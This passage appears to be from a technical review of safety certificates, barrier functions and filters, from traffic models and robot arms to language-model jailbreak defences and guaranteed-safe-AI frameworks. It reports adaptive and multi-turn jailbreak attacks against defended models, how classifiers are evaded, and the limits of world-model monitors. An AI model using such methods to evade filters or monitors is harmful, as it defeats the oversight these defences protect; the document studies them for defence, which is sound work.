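The 1,000-segment road has such a state. At a density of 10, each segment passes on 15(1 − e^(−0.7)) = 7.55 cars per unit of time, and at most 7.5 enter the road. If every segment is at 10, the first one therefore empties slightly and the others don't change. The box of densities from 0 to 10 is invariant. It contains all the starting states, which go up to 5, and is far below the unsafe density of 40. The certificate is h = 10 minus the highest density, and it needs no training.

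The oscillator network is simpler still. Every oscillator starts with a phase between 0 and π/16, and no phase may exceed π/8. Each oscillator has its own input, and links pull the phases of connected oscillators together. With all the inputs at zero, every link either pulls the highest phase down or has no effect on it, so the highest phase can never rise and the network is safe with its controller switched off.

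A safe controller for these systems is easy to find if one exists. Lower inputs lead to lower states, so if any controller keeps the system out of an upper-closed unsafe set, holding every input at its minimum does too. For the car, that means full braking. A certificate is still useful as a safety filter because it shows when other inputs are allowed.

On the road and the population model, two older kinds of monotone network produced no certificate in 12 hours, and only the new design succeeded. Its success on the road may be partly due to a branch that computes the largest state variable directly, because a certificate for the road can be written in terms of that number alone.

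The proofs are still valid, and not every monotone system has such an easy certificate. The car's position never decreases, so a box is invariant only if the car stands still in it, and a useful certificate needs the curved edge d = v²/16. Tests with thousands of variables and a curved edge like this one would be better evidence about learning.

### Fitting other systems into monotone ones

Alavi and colleagues argue that the restriction to monotone systems loses little generality, because any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one. The larger system has twice as many variables, because it tracks an upper and a lower limit for each original variable. Each limit changes as if the other variables were at whichever of their limits push it further outward. The original system stays safe if all these limits stay safe.

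But the limits can spread apart while the real system settles. The spiralling system from the section on checking shows this:

dx₁/dt = −0.1x₁ + 5x₂, dx₂/dt = −5x₁ − 0.1x₂

Its distance from the target shrinks by about 10% a second. In the embedding, let w₁ and w₂ be the gaps between the upper and lower limits. They follow

dw₁/dt = −0.1w₁ + 5w₂, dw₂/dt = 5w₁ − 0.1w₂

If both gaps start equal, they grow 134-fold in one second. The limits treat x₁ and x₂ as if both could take their worst values at the same time, and interval arithmetic is loose for the same reason. The theorem guarantees a certificate whenever the embedding is safe, but a safe system may have an unsafe embedding. None of the experiments used an embedding, so there is no evidence yet that this route works for a robot or an aircraft.

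### Splitting a system into parts

Many large systems consist of small parts that affect each other weakly. Suppose n parts form a ring, each with one state variable that decays by itself but picks up some influence from its two neighbours:

dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + c(xᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ₊₁)

Take V = x₁² + … + xₙ². Since 2xᵢxⱼ is at most xᵢ² + xⱼ², the neighbours can add at most 4cV to the rate of change, so

dV/dt ≤ −(2 − 4c)V

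For c = 0.1 this is −1.6V, so the ring settles however many parts it has. For c = 0.6 the argument fails because the ring is unstable. If all the variables are equal, each grows at a rate of 0.2xᵢ, even though every part is stable on its own.

Conditions such as c < 0.5, called small-gain conditions, require that a disturbance passed from part to part comes back smaller than it left. With nonlinear parts, each part gets its own function Vᵢ, and a verifier checks how fast Vᵢ falls for given states of the neighbours. In the ring, each check involves three variables. At 100 cells per axis, 1,000 parts need 10⁹ cells in total, while a single grid over the whole ring would need 10²⁰⁰⁰ cells. The program that checks a million cells a second would finish the 10⁹ in about 17 minutes.

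Lars Grüne (2021) applied this idea to neural networks in *Computing Lyapunov Functions Using Deep Neural Networks*. If a system has a Lyapunov function that is a sum of functions, each depending on a small part of the state, a deep network can approximate it to a fixed accuracy with a number of neurons that grows only polynomially with the number of state variables. He also showed that systems satisfying a small-gain condition have Lyapunov functions of this form. The theorem bounds the size of the network, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find the right weights or that a verifier can check the result. His numerical examples went up to ten dimensions.

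In *Compositionally Verifiable Vector Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stability Analysis of Interconnected Nonlinear Systems*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2024) trained a network for each part of a system and verified each network separately. They then combined the results to verify systems too large for an SMT solver to check as a whole.

This kind of split suits power grids and groups of vehicles that keep their distance from each other, but it suits a walking robot much less well, because moving one leg immediately changes the load on the other. The small-gain condition also uses worst-case bounds on how much the parts influence each other, so a stable system can fail it.

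### One certificate for many agents

The problem also becomes smaller when the robots are identical, because they can all use the same certificate. Each robot evaluates h on its own state and those of its neighbours within sensing range. In *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates* (2021), Qin and colleagues trained such a function together with a controller on eight agents and used the controller with up to 1,024. GCBF+ uses a graph neural network, which can take any number of neighbours as input, and was also tested with up to 1,024 agents.

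The theorem behind GCBF+ covers groups of any size. It guarantees that no two agents ever collide if one function satisfies the barrier condition for every possible neighbourhood and does not drop suddenly when a new neighbour comes into range. Zhang and colleagues learned the function from sampled states, and nobody has proved that the trained networks meet these conditions. Their results for 1,024 agents are shares of simulated agents that stayed safe. Even if that share were 99.9%, about one agent per run would still collide.

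Verifying the function would require checking only one neighbourhood rather than the whole group, but even that may be too large. If each drone has six state variables and reacts to eight neighbours, a drone and its neighbours together have 54 variables, far more than any general-purpose verifier in the table has handled.

The theorem also assumes that every agent follows the same rule. Two cars approaching head-on, each travelling at 20 m/s, need 25 m each to stop, so a shared certificate allows a gap of 50 m. If only one brakes, it travels 25 m in the 2.5 seconds it takes to stop, while the other would travel 50 m, so they collide.

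### A statistical estimate of the worst state

Zanotta and colleagues keep the system whole and give up the proof. Their method takes a candidate V and estimates the highest value of dV/dt on the sublevel set, apart from a small core around the target that some other method has already certified. It works like this:

1. Start many searches at random states. Each one climbs dV/dt in small steps with some random noise added.
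2. Divide the final values into blocks and keep the highest value in each block.
3. Fit an extreme-value distribution to these maxima. This is the family of distributions that the maxima of large samples approach.
4. Compute where the fitted distribution ends. Under the method's assumptions, this endpoint estimates the true maximum of dV/dt.
5. Repeat the fit on resampled data to get an upper confidence limit for the endpoint. Accept V if this limit is below zero and the distribution fits the data well enough.

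The guarantee depends on the searches having run long enough to settle into a known random pattern. Zanotta and colleagues have no bound on how long that takes, so they call the result a conditional certificate. If every search misses a narrow region of violations, the maxima don't reflect it, and the fit can still be good.

SCORE was conservative on the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard two-dimensional test system. Sum-of-squares programming certified 95% of the true region of attraction, while SCORE certified 83% using the same polynomial at 99% confidence. With a V that Zanotta and colleagues had trained by a simpler method, SCORE certified 37%.

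The scaling test used linear systems, dx/dt = Mx, with a dense matrix M and a ten-minute time limit. Two methods that combine neural networks with SMT solvers stopped at two variables, and a third stopped at ten. The sum-of-squares method stopped at 20. SCORE accepted a system with 500 variables at a nominal confidence of 99.99%.

For a linear system, however, anybody can compute a Lyapunov function directly. With V = xᵀPx,

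dV/dt = xᵀ(MᵀP + PM)x

Setting MᵀP + PM = −I gives a set of linear equations for P, which standard software solves in seconds for 500 variables. If P is already given, it is enough to check that the largest eigenvalue of MᵀP + PM is negative. If V is quadratic, a proof for the core that SCORE takes as certified would also cover every other state, because dV/dt at a state ten times as far from the target in the same direction is exactly 100 times as large, with the same sign.

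So the test shows that the sampling can run in 500 dimensions, but not that it would find a violation there. Checking that would require giving SCORE false candidates of the same size and counting how many it accepts, and Zanotta and colleagues report no such experiment.

There is also a reason to expect trouble. Near an ordinary smooth maximum in N dimensions, the chance that a sample comes within z of the highest value is proportional to z^(N/2). For N = 500 the exponent is 250, so samples become extremely rare close to the maximum. The shape parameter of the fitted distribution should then be −2/N = −0.004, and the formula for the endpoint divides by it:

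endpoint = μ + σ/0.004 = μ + 250σ

where μ and σ are the fitted location and scale. With a shape of −0.008 the endpoint would be μ + 125σ. But a fit to 1,000 maxima typically gets the shape wrong by about 0.02, so it can't tell these cases apart, or even tell whether an endpoint exists. In two dimensions the shape is −1 and an error of 0.02 hardly matters. The paper gives no fitted shape for the 500-dimensional test.

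The linear test doesn't quite satisfy the theorem's assumptions either. With a quadratic V, dV/dt is highest on the edge of the core. From there it falls linearly with distance outwards but quadratically with distance along the edge, whereas the theorem requires the same power in all directions. The conclusion still holds, but with an exponent of 250.5 instead of 250.

### Is dimension the obstacle, or missing structure?

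For a single method on systems without special structure, extra variables do seem to increase computing time greatly. Wei and colleagues' verifier took seconds for the cart and pole and hours for the robot arm, although the systems also differed in other ways. In Kranzlmüller and colleagues' experiments, the time PRoTECT needed for linear systems grew about ninefold with every two extra variables. At that rate, a system with 20 variables would take more than a year.

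Other results from the same experiments suggest that dimension alone does not determine how hard a system is to certify. Set-based training needed 3,187 rounds on average for the linear system with six variables and only 643 for the one with eight. It needed 65 rounds for the Ratschan system with three variables and 399 for the one with nine, but 1,799 for the Exponential system, which has only two variables. FOSSIL was quick even on the Ratschan system with nine variables, but when Alavi and colleagues ran it on their population model, it took 47.5 seconds with two variables and found no certificate in 12 hours with three. Their own method, which relied on the model being monotone, handled 2,000 variables in about a minute.

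That last comparison is the best evidence that missing structure is the main obstacle, since the dynamics are of the same type and only the knowledge about them differs. Its weakness is that the structured tests were so easy that some can be proved in one line. But the easy proofs support the same conclusion, because a thousand road segments are no harder to certify than two once somebody notices that more traffic now never leads to less traffic later. When a verifier has only the equations, dimension becomes the limit, and proofs for nonlinear systems stop at around ten variables.

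Adding a neural controller can also destroy a system's structure. Suppose a controller sensibly lets fewer cars onto the road when segment 500 fills up. A higher density in segment 500 then lowers the density at the entrance, so the closed loop is no longer monotone and the corner checks prove nothing about it. Alavi and colleagues avoid this by allowing only monotone controllers, which may never lower an input when a state variable rises. An engineer who wants a proof for a large system may have to accept such limits on the controller before training starts.

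## Do invariance arguments work on images, learned world models and language models?

An invariance proof needs a state, a rule for how the state changes and a set of unsafe states. Nobody can write these down for an open bag of sweets in a robot's gripper, or for a conversation. Researchers have therefore used numbers from inside a neural network as the state, and in most cases trained further networks to supply the other parts. The table shows what four methods use for each part, with the car for comparison.

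| Method | State | Dynamics | Input | Unsafe set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car and wall | distance and speed | equations of motion | braking | contact with the wall |
| Latent safety filter | a network's summary of camera images | a network that predicts the next summary | the robot's motion | images labelled as failures |
| BarrierSteer | one layer's numbers for the latest token | the input alone sets the rate of change | a correction to those numbers | responses labelled as harmful |
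| Barrier Lyapunov filter | all tokens in an idealised transformer | the equations of that transformer | a change to the first token | a toxicity score above a threshold |
| Dialogue barrier | a network's summary of the user's messages | a network trained on recorded conversations | the user's next message | answers that a language model scored as harmful |

The state has to be complete, meaning that the present state and the input determine what happens next, or at least its probabilities. A single photograph of the car may show that it is 25 m from the wall, but not how fast it is going. At 10 m/s the car can stop with almost 19 m to spare, and at 25 m/s it will crash, but no function of the photograph alone can distinguish the two cases.

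### Robots that see through cameras

In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) built safety filters from a world model, a pair of networks trained on recordings of a robot. One network compresses the camera images into a vector z, the latent state. The other predicts the next z from the current z and the robot's action. They also trained a separate classifier ℓ(z) to be positive on images labelled safe and negative on images of failures.

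The barrier function is then the value function from the section on training, with z as the state:

h(z) = min( ℓ(z), highest h(next z) over the robot's actions )

Nakamura and colleagues trained a network to approximate this h on the world model's predictions, so the robot did not have to cause new failures at this stage. In the manipulation tasks, the filter predicts the next state for each proposed action. If h at that state is below a small positive threshold, a safety policy takes over.

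| Task | Runs | Failures without the filter | Failures with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated arm lifts a block from between two others without toppling them | 50 | 36% | 20% |
| Real arm lifts an open bag of Skittles, poor controller | 15 | 11 runs | 4 runs |
| Real arm lifts an open bag of Skittles, good controller | 15 | 1 run | 1 run |

One test used a simulated car that had to steer around an obstacle, a problem with an exact solution for comparison. The safety policy that worked from images failed from 10 of 250 starting states that the exact solution keeps safe. A policy trained the same way on the car's true position and heading failed from four of them, so working from images led to only slightly more failures in this test.

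With the poor controller, the filter probably helped, since a gap this large would arise about 3% of the time if the filter had no effect. Three of the four remaining failures each involved a single spilled sweet. But with four failures in 15 runs, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 8% and 55%.

None of this is a proof, as Nakamura and colleagues say. The world model, the classifier and the approximation of h may each be wrong, and nobody has worked out how their errors combine. The real robot's latent state has 98,304 numbers, while proofs for general nonlinear systems have only handled up to around ten variables. Even an exact h would protect the robot only from failures that its world model can predict.

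The filter, trained on red Skittles bags, also prevented spills with green and purple ones, and with a black cloth on the table. It failed with classic and peanut M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the image encoder represented the new bags as similar to the old ones, but the transition network had no data on how they move. The first premise from the car example failed here because the model was of a different bag.

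A wrong world model can also make a filter too cautious. When the training data for the simulated car contained no right turns, the filter classed states as unsafe if the car could avoid the obstacle only by turning right.

The training method also brings back a time limit. To make training converge, Nakamura and colleagues add a discount factor γ just below 1:

h = (1 − γ)ℓ + γ min( ℓ, highest next h )

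Suppose ℓ is 1 before a failure and −1 from then on, and the failure is certain to happen in n steps. Working backwards from the failure gives h = 1 − 2γⁿ. With γ = 0.99, h is positive when n is 69 or more, so the filter would class a state as safe even if failure were certain in 69 steps. At the real robot's 15 steps a second, that is 4.6 seconds. Spills happen faster than this, so the limit may matter little here, but the filter does not guarantee safety for all time.

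In the simulated tasks, the world model gives several possible next states, and the method averages h over them. If h is 1 in nine cases out of ten and −1 in the tenth, the average is 0.8, so the filter allows an action with a 10% chance of leading to failure. Nakamura and colleagues note that the method could use the worst of several predictions instead.

### The state of a language model

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its weights turn the text so far into probabilities for the next token, so the text so far is a complete state and the program itself is the dynamics. Engineers therefore know the dynamics more precisely than they know those of a physical system such as a car's brakes. The problem is that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 tokens, and there is no formula for identifying the harmful ones. In a conversation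 the user also adds text, and engineers have no equation for what the user will write.

Researchers therefore look for a shorter description, such as the hidden state, the vector that each layer of the model computes for a token. This vector reflects the whole text up to that token, because each layer can use the vectors of earlier tokens. But it is not a complete state, because the model also uses the earlier tokens' vectors at every layer to produce the next token. Two texts that share one vector at one layer can thus continue differently.

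### Correcting the hidden state

BarrierSteer, from Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, treats a classifier on hidden states as a barrier function. It works in three steps:

1. Run the language model on safe and harmful responses and record the hidden state of every token at layer 20.
2. Train a network h(z) that is non-negative on hidden states from safe responses and negative on those from harmful ones.
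3. During generation, compare the new hidden state with the previous one. The difference, v, serves as the rate of change. If v violates the barrier condition, replace it with the nearest u that satisfies it.

The third step is the usual safety filter, and the corrected state is the previous state plus u. With a single barrier function, a short formula gives u, and the correction takes 2.4 milliseconds per corrected token on the smallest model. An older method that searches for the corrected state by gradient descent takes 191 milliseconds.

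Several classifiers can work together, for example one for each type of harm. BarrierSteer merges them into

h = −(1/κ) ln( e^(−κh₁) + … + e^(−κh_K) )

which is smooth and never above the lowest of the K values. With 14 classifiers and κ = 100, it is at most 0.026 below the lowest, so merging makes the filter only slightly stricter.

Tran and colleagues prove that the set h ≥ 0 is locally forward invariant. Their dynamics are dz/dt = u with no limit on u, so the filter can move the hidden state anywhere. A car with such dynamics could stop instantly from any speed. Inside the set, u = 0 satisfies the barrier condition whatever h is. The theorem would hold even if h were a smooth classifier trained on random labels, provided its gradient does not vanish where the filter has to correct. Safety therefore depends entirely on how well the classifier matches real harm.

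The proof also assumes that the next state continues from the corrected one, which is wrong for a transformer. A standard transformer computes the next token's vector at layer 20 from the layers below, and the correction leaves the earlier tokens' vectors in those layers unchanged. The correction can therefore change the next vector at layer 20 only by changing which token the model picks. Tran and colleagues claim only a local approximation over one step, and their program checks the classifier again at every token.

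The measured effect was also much larger than the theorem guarantees. For a state outside the set, the theorem guarantees that the violation shrinks by a fraction α per token. The main experiments used α = 0.01, so 37% of the violation could remain after 100 tokens. The measured effect must have another explanation, most likely that the classifier's gradient is a good direction to push the model.

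The experiments used four models from 2023 and 2024. Training used 320 behaviours from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and testing used 80 others. The nine "standard" attacks in the table also supplied training data. The adaptive attack, which is optimised against the defended model, appeared only in the test. XSTest measures how often a model refuses harmless prompts, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. Each cell gives the percentage without BarrierSteer, then with it.

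| Model | Standard attacks that succeed | Adaptive attacks that succeed | Harmless prompts refused | Mathematics problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9b | 19.5 → 0.0 | 70 → 53 | 28.0 → 32.0 | 74.2 → 73.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 74 → 20 | 20.4 → 21.0 | 64.2 → 62.6 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 72 → 2 | 41.6 → 43.4 | 20.9 → 20.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 62 → 25 | 27.6 → 29.4 | 24.9 → 13.0 |

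Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by less than two points on every model. The drop in mathematics scores on Qwen2-1.5B is harder to explain. Three other steering methods caused the same drop, and making α ten times smaller did not remove it, so the strength of the correction is probably not the cause.

The results on Gemma-2-9b show why a good test result cannot replace verification. On the 80 test behaviours, no standard attack succeeded in any of five training runs, but an attack that searched for the classifier's weaknesses succeeded 53% of the time on average, with wide variation between runs. For the car, the second premise required the condition to hold at every state, and an adaptive attacker looks for states where it fails. In BarrierSteer nobody verified the condition, and the training loss does not include it, since the loss only trains the classifier to separate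 safe hidden states from harmful ones.

A larger α blocks more adaptive attacks but makes the model much less useful. On Qwen2-1.5B, raising α from 0.01 to 0.3 cut the attack success rate from 25% to 1%, but the model then refused 70% of the harmless prompts, and its MMLU score fell from 56 to 44.

Tran and colleagues acknowledge the main limit of their guarantees, which apply to hidden states, not to the text, and depend on whether the learned barriers capture the intended safety property.

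### A proof for an idealised transformer

*Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach. It has a complete state and a real proof, but it does not use a real language model. Its system is a transformer with continuous depth, in which each token is a point that moves over an ellipsoid as it passes through the layers. A smooth toxicity score depends on the last token, and h is a chosen threshold minus that score. The filter changes only the first token, which affects the last one through attention. The input therefore appears in the second derivative of h, as it does for a car when h depends only on position.

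Their aim is to keep h above a margin ε, and not merely above zero. They use a barrier Lyapunov function, which grows without limit as h approaches the margin:

V = ln( h / (h − ε) )

With ε = 0.1, V is 0.4 at h = 0.3, 2.4 at h = 0.11 and 4.6 at h = 0.101. The filter enforces

dV/dt ≤ −β(V − V_c)

where V_c is the value of V at a comfortable distance such as h = 0.3. Whenever V is above V_c it has to fall, so it never exceeds the larger of its starting value and V_c. It therefore stays finite, and h cannot reach ε.

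The variable t is depth in the network, so "for all time" means for any number of layers. In a language model, the theorem therefore covers one pass, which produces one token. It does not cover a whole answer, and the equations leave out the sampling step that links one token to the next. The guarantee also ends if the state leaves a region where the first token has enough influence on the score, and nobody has proved that region invariant. The theorem assumes that the prompt does not start too close to the margin or move toward it too fast, which is the fourth premise in the car example.

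The only test simulated two tokens on a circle with one attention head and used no language data. In 150 runs, the new filter's median closest approach to the edge was h = 0.34, compared with 0.08 for an ordinary barrier filter. This comparison is not quite fair, because the ordinary filter was not required to keep a margin. A barrier condition on h − 0.1 would also have kept h at or above 0.1. The new filter used 56 times as much control effort as the ordinary one, and the theory sets no limit on the input.

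Two of the 150 runs violated the margin that the theorem guarantees. Singh and colleagues suspect that the gaps between the filter's updates caused this, since the proof assumes the filter acts continuously, but they did not test it. They make no claims about deployed language models.

### Conversations as trajectories

A harmful request may be spread over several messages that each look harmless. Hu, Robey and Liu (2025), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, therefore make a whole turn of conversation one time step. A standard program turns each message into a vector u, and a network updates a state x of 768 numbers:

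x(next) = f(x, u)

A second network predicts how harmful the next answer will be on a five-point scale. With the sign convention used here, h(x, u) is the predicted probability of the most likely safe score minus the predicted probability of an unsafe score. The filter blocks a message if h is at or below a threshold η.

The user chooses the input here, whereas the controller chose it in the car's proof, so invariance has to hold for every message the user might send. Nobody can list those messages, so Hu and colleagues assume that each message in their recorded attacks was the worst possible one at that point. A cleverer attacker breaks this assumption. The training loss does include an invariance term, which penalizes cases where h does not stay positive at the next turn. Hu and colleagues exclude the last three turns of each conversation from this term because harm may already be unavoidable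 there. They chose the number three by trial and error. For the car, the corresponding point is the stopping distance, which follows from the physics.

The state is incomplete because f receives the user's messages but not the model's answers. If one model refuses a request and another complies, the filter ends up in the same state for both. Hu and colleagues assume that the same messages lead to much the same answers. They trained f on conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo and also used it on other models, although a certificate for one system may not hold for another.

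The filter worked on the other models anyway. The attack figures below are averages over three kinds of multi-turn attack, and the last column is a quality score from 1 to 10 for ordinary conversations.

| Model | Filter | Attacks that succeed | MMLU | Conversation quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | none | 43% | 66.0 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | η = 0 | 26% | 64.5 | 7.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | η = 0.001 | 12% | 46.7 | 7.4 |
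| Phi-4 | none | 37% | 78.5 | 8.2 |
| Phi-4 | η = 0 | 21% | 76.7 | 8.2 |
| Phi-4 | η = 0.001 | 10% | 56.1 | 7.8 |
| GPT-4o | none | 63% | not reported | 9.4 |
| GPT-4o | η = 0.001 | 21% | not reported | 8.8 |

Hu and colleagues write that their method achieves "invariant safety" at each turn, but the phrase describes the aim of the training, since no attack would succeed in a verified invariant set. The stricter threshold also lowers both open models' MMLU scores by about 20 points, because the filter blocks general-knowledge questions unlike anything in its training data. A change of 0.001 has such a large effect because h can be very small. In one published conversation, h was 0.0010 and 0.0011 at two acceptable turns and −0.0002 at the harmful one.

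*TRACE* (2026), a later method for judging whole conversations, uses the released version of the filter as a baseline and calls it the closest published defence of its kind with released code.

### When the system can always stop

A car's momentum can make a crash unavoidable long before it happens, but a language model that only writes text can refuse at any turn. Refusal is a fallback manoeuvre that always works. By the recipe used for the car, every conversation without harm so far then lies in the largest invariant set. Safety requires only a correct judgement of the next answer, in the light of the whole conversation, before the user sees it. (A program that acts in the world is different, since stopping halfway through moving a hospital's records could itself do harm.)

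The safety guarantee therefore depends almost entirely on the fifth premise, that the written unsafe set contains the harm, and the labels used to define that set are weak. BarrierSteer labels every token of a harmful response "harmful", including a polite opening sentence. Hu and colleagues used GPT-4o both to score the training conversations and to decide which attacks succeeded. If GPT-4o overlooks some type of harm, the filter never learns it and the test does not count it.

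The third premise, that the certified controller is the one that runs, also has to be checked. BarrierSteer's classifiers read the hidden states of one set of weights, so a developer who fine-tunes the model would have to retrain and retest the classifiers. The dialogue filter avoids this problem because it reads only text.

### Using the filters without a proof

These filters are still useful as ordinary safeguards because they cut harmful outputs substantially and a developer can add them without retraining the language model. Nobody has a formula for the unsafe set when the harm is a spill or bad advice, so the practical alternatives to a learned filter are another learned method or no safeguard.

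Some of the borrowed control theory also seems to help. When Hu and colleagues removed the invariance term from training, average attack success on Llama-3-8B with η = 0 rose from 26% to 33%. The term probably trains the network to detect early signs of an attack, which gives it another chance to catch the attack if it misclassifies the harmful turn itself. When they trained without two of the three kinds of attack, the filter still reduced the success rate of those two from about 41% to 16%. When Tran and colleagues used their classifier only to trigger a fixed correction, it blocked fewer attacks than a correction along the classifier's gradient.

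A developer who uses such a filter should judge it as a detector, by how often it misses harm and how often it blocks harmless requests. The test should include adaptive attacks, because Gemma-2-9b would have scored perfectly with only the standard ones.

Language models can also help with certificates without being part of the certified system. In *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a language model turns a driver's instructions into a formula for the safe set of a lane-keeping car. The certificate covers the car, whose simulated state has twelve physical variables, under uncertain road friction. At every step, it keeps the expected probability of staying safe for the next T steps above a chosen level. Because this time limit moves forward with each step, the permitted risk can add up over successive periods. The proof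 holds for whatever safe set the language model writes, so a misunderstood instruction would give a valid certificate for the wrong set.

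## What would such certificates add to proposals for guaranteed safe AI?

A certificate proves that a system stays within a specified safe set, assuming a given model of the world. Some AI researchers want powerful AI systems in general to come with such proofs. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out a common framework for these proposals in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that testing can find failures but cannot rule them out, and that developers of dangerous AI systems should have to demonstrate safety to at least the standard that applies to aircraft and nuclear power plants.

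### World model, specification and verifier

The framework has three parts. A world model describes how the AI's actions change the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification in that world model.

In the formal definition, a policy π is the AI's rule for choosing actions based on everything it has observed and done. The world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of π and m, and the verifier computes or estimates this number. The system counts as guaranteed safe if the result lies in a permitted range.

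A barrier certificate fits this definition. Let ψ be the probability that the system never enters the unsafe set, under the worst-case distributions that m allows. A deterministic barrier function proves that ψ = 1, and a stochastic one with B ≤ 0.001 at the start proves that ψ ≥ 0.999.

| Part of the framework | The car and the wall |
|---|---|
| World model | the equations of motion, with 8 m/s² of braking |
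| Safety specification | the car never reaches d = 0 |
| Policy | the neural controller and its safety filter |
| Proof | h = d − v²/16 and a check of the barrier condition |

Dalrymple and colleagues say that engineers already routinely specify guarantees that a controller will stay in a safe region. They rank verifiers from level 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to level 10 (a proof short enough for people to read) and consider level 8 the minimum for strong guarantees. A verified neural certificate reaches level 9 (a sound bound on the probability of failure). The short formula that LLM2Cert proved safe for a system with two variables reaches level 10.

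World models have a separate scale, from 0 to 5, so a system can combine an excellent proof with a poor world model. A learned black-box simulator, like the one used for the robot that lifted bags of sweets, is only at level 1. Causal models that human experts have fully audited are at level 3, and models proved to follow from the laws of physics are at level 4.

The framework allows guarantees with or without a time limit. With a limit, the AI has to pass verification again before the limit expires, or else shut down or move to a safe mode. A shorter period makes verification easier and limits the damage from an uncertain world model, since the guarantee weakens with every step at which the model may be wrong. Where the probabilities are unknown, the world model can list the possibilities, and the verifier has to cover them all. Dalrymple and colleagues also want a program to watch for signs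 that the model is wrong, and a backup system to take over if the program finds any.

### How a finite plan should end

A plan that is safe for T steps may end in a state from which harm is unavoidable, as when the car coasts toward the wall for two seconds.

Invariance removes this problem without requiring a proof that the main AI is safe for all time. Suppose a simple backup controller can keep the system inside a set C whenever it starts there, and C contains no unsafe states. The verifier accepts a plan only if it is safe for T steps and ends inside C. Before the plan runs out, the AI proposes another one. If the verifier rejects the new plan, the system finishes the current one, and the backup then takes over and keeps it inside C. The system therefore stays safe for all time, although each plan covers only T steps.

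For the car, whose backup is full braking, the verifier would reject the plan to coast for two seconds. It would accept a plan to coast for one second, which ends at h = 0, the limit of what is acceptable.

Such certificates define exactly the "safe state" to which a backup system should bring the machine. The verifier doesn't have to examine the main AI, but it still has to handle the world model, and proofs for general nonlinear systems have so far only worked with up to about ten state variables.

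### A harm that takes a hundred hours

Suppose an AI system runs a town's water supply, and a contaminant is building up in a reservoir. Let q be the contaminant's level as a fraction of the harmful level. q starts at 0 and grows by 0.01 an hour whatever the AI does. A safety check covering the first 24 hours passes because q reaches only 0.24, but q reaches 1, the harmful level, at hour 100.

If q is part of the state, no certificate can exist. An invariant set that contains a state with q = 0 must also contain the state an hour later, with q = 0.01, and so on up to q = 1, which is unsafe. The same argument applies from any other starting level below 1, so the only invariant safe set is the empty one.

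The search for a certificate fails accordingly. With h = 1 − q and α = 0.1, the barrier condition is

−0.01 ≥ −0.1(1 − q)

which holds up to q = 0.9 and fails above it. A larger α moves the failure closer to q = 1 but never removes it. The verifier returns states with a high q as counterexamples, and the engineer can see from these that the contaminant is the problem. (The failed search alone would not prove that the system is dangerous.)

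A 100-hour simulation would reveal the same problem, but somebody would have to know that 100 hours is long enough. If q grew by 0.0001 an hour, the harm would take 10,000 hours, or nearly 14 months, to occur. The barrier condition would still involve only the present state and its rate of change.

Repeating the 24-hour check every day is a more serious alternative. If the model contains q, the checks at hours 0, 24, 48 and 72 pass, and the one at hour 96 fails, leaving four hours to act. That is enough time if an operator can close a valve, but not if the reservoir needs ten hours of cleaning. The search for an invariant set finds the problem before the system starts.

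It can also guide the repair. Suppose the engineer adds a pump that flushes the reservoir and lowers q by up to 0.05 an hour. Running the pump at a fifth of its power cancels the growth, so the set q ≤ 0.9 can then be invariant. A safety filter would start the pump before q exceeds 0.9, and the certificate would exist.

Now suppose the world model includes pressures and tank levels but leaves out q. The verifier may correctly accept a certificate for those variables, yet the town's water still becomes harmful at hour 100. A better verifier would not help, because it too would check the certificate only against the model.

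A monitor that compares the model's predictions with reality can detect the contaminant only if q affects something the monitor measures. If the contaminant shifts a pressure reading by 0.1q and the monitor tolerates an error of 0.05, the alarm sounds when q passes 0.5, around hour 50.

Computer security has real cases of such hidden quantities. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical properties of the hardware. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads a row of memory so often that bits flip in neighboring rows. A proof about software normally assumes that memory keeps what the program writes there, so it has no variable for the electric charge that leaks from the memory cells.

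The definition of guaranteed safe AI requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. But no verifier can confirm that the model does this, because any effect the model omits is also absent from everything the verifier checks.

### Can anyone model people and institutions?

Many of the harms that worry AI researchers involve human bodies, human decisions or whole economies. Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules from which a program could derive guarantees. Dickson adds that even with such rules, it would be very hard to get accurate enough models and data about the starting conditions. These difficulties affect the first and fourth premises of the car's proof, that the model is right and that the system starts inside the set.

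Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, likening the biology required for some proposals to a thousand years of progress in the field. The applications that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest include a system for screening DNA orders, and its world model would have to relate molecular structure to disease.

Dalrymple and colleagues partly agree. They write that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells. But the first of their three replies to the claim that the world is too complex to model is that a model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee but keeps it from being overstated. Martinez Suñe likewise objects to Dickson's description of the approach as a promise of zero failures, since a specification may instead limit the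 probability of harm.

Their second reply is that if an AI is dangerous because it can reliably carry out complicated plans, it must be able to predict the world, so a sufficiently accurate model must be possible. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a planner can correct its mistakes as it goes and needs to find only one route that works, while a proof has to cover every state the system might reach, using a model that people can audit. Similarly, a strong chess player can win nearly every game without being able to prove that any opening move wins.

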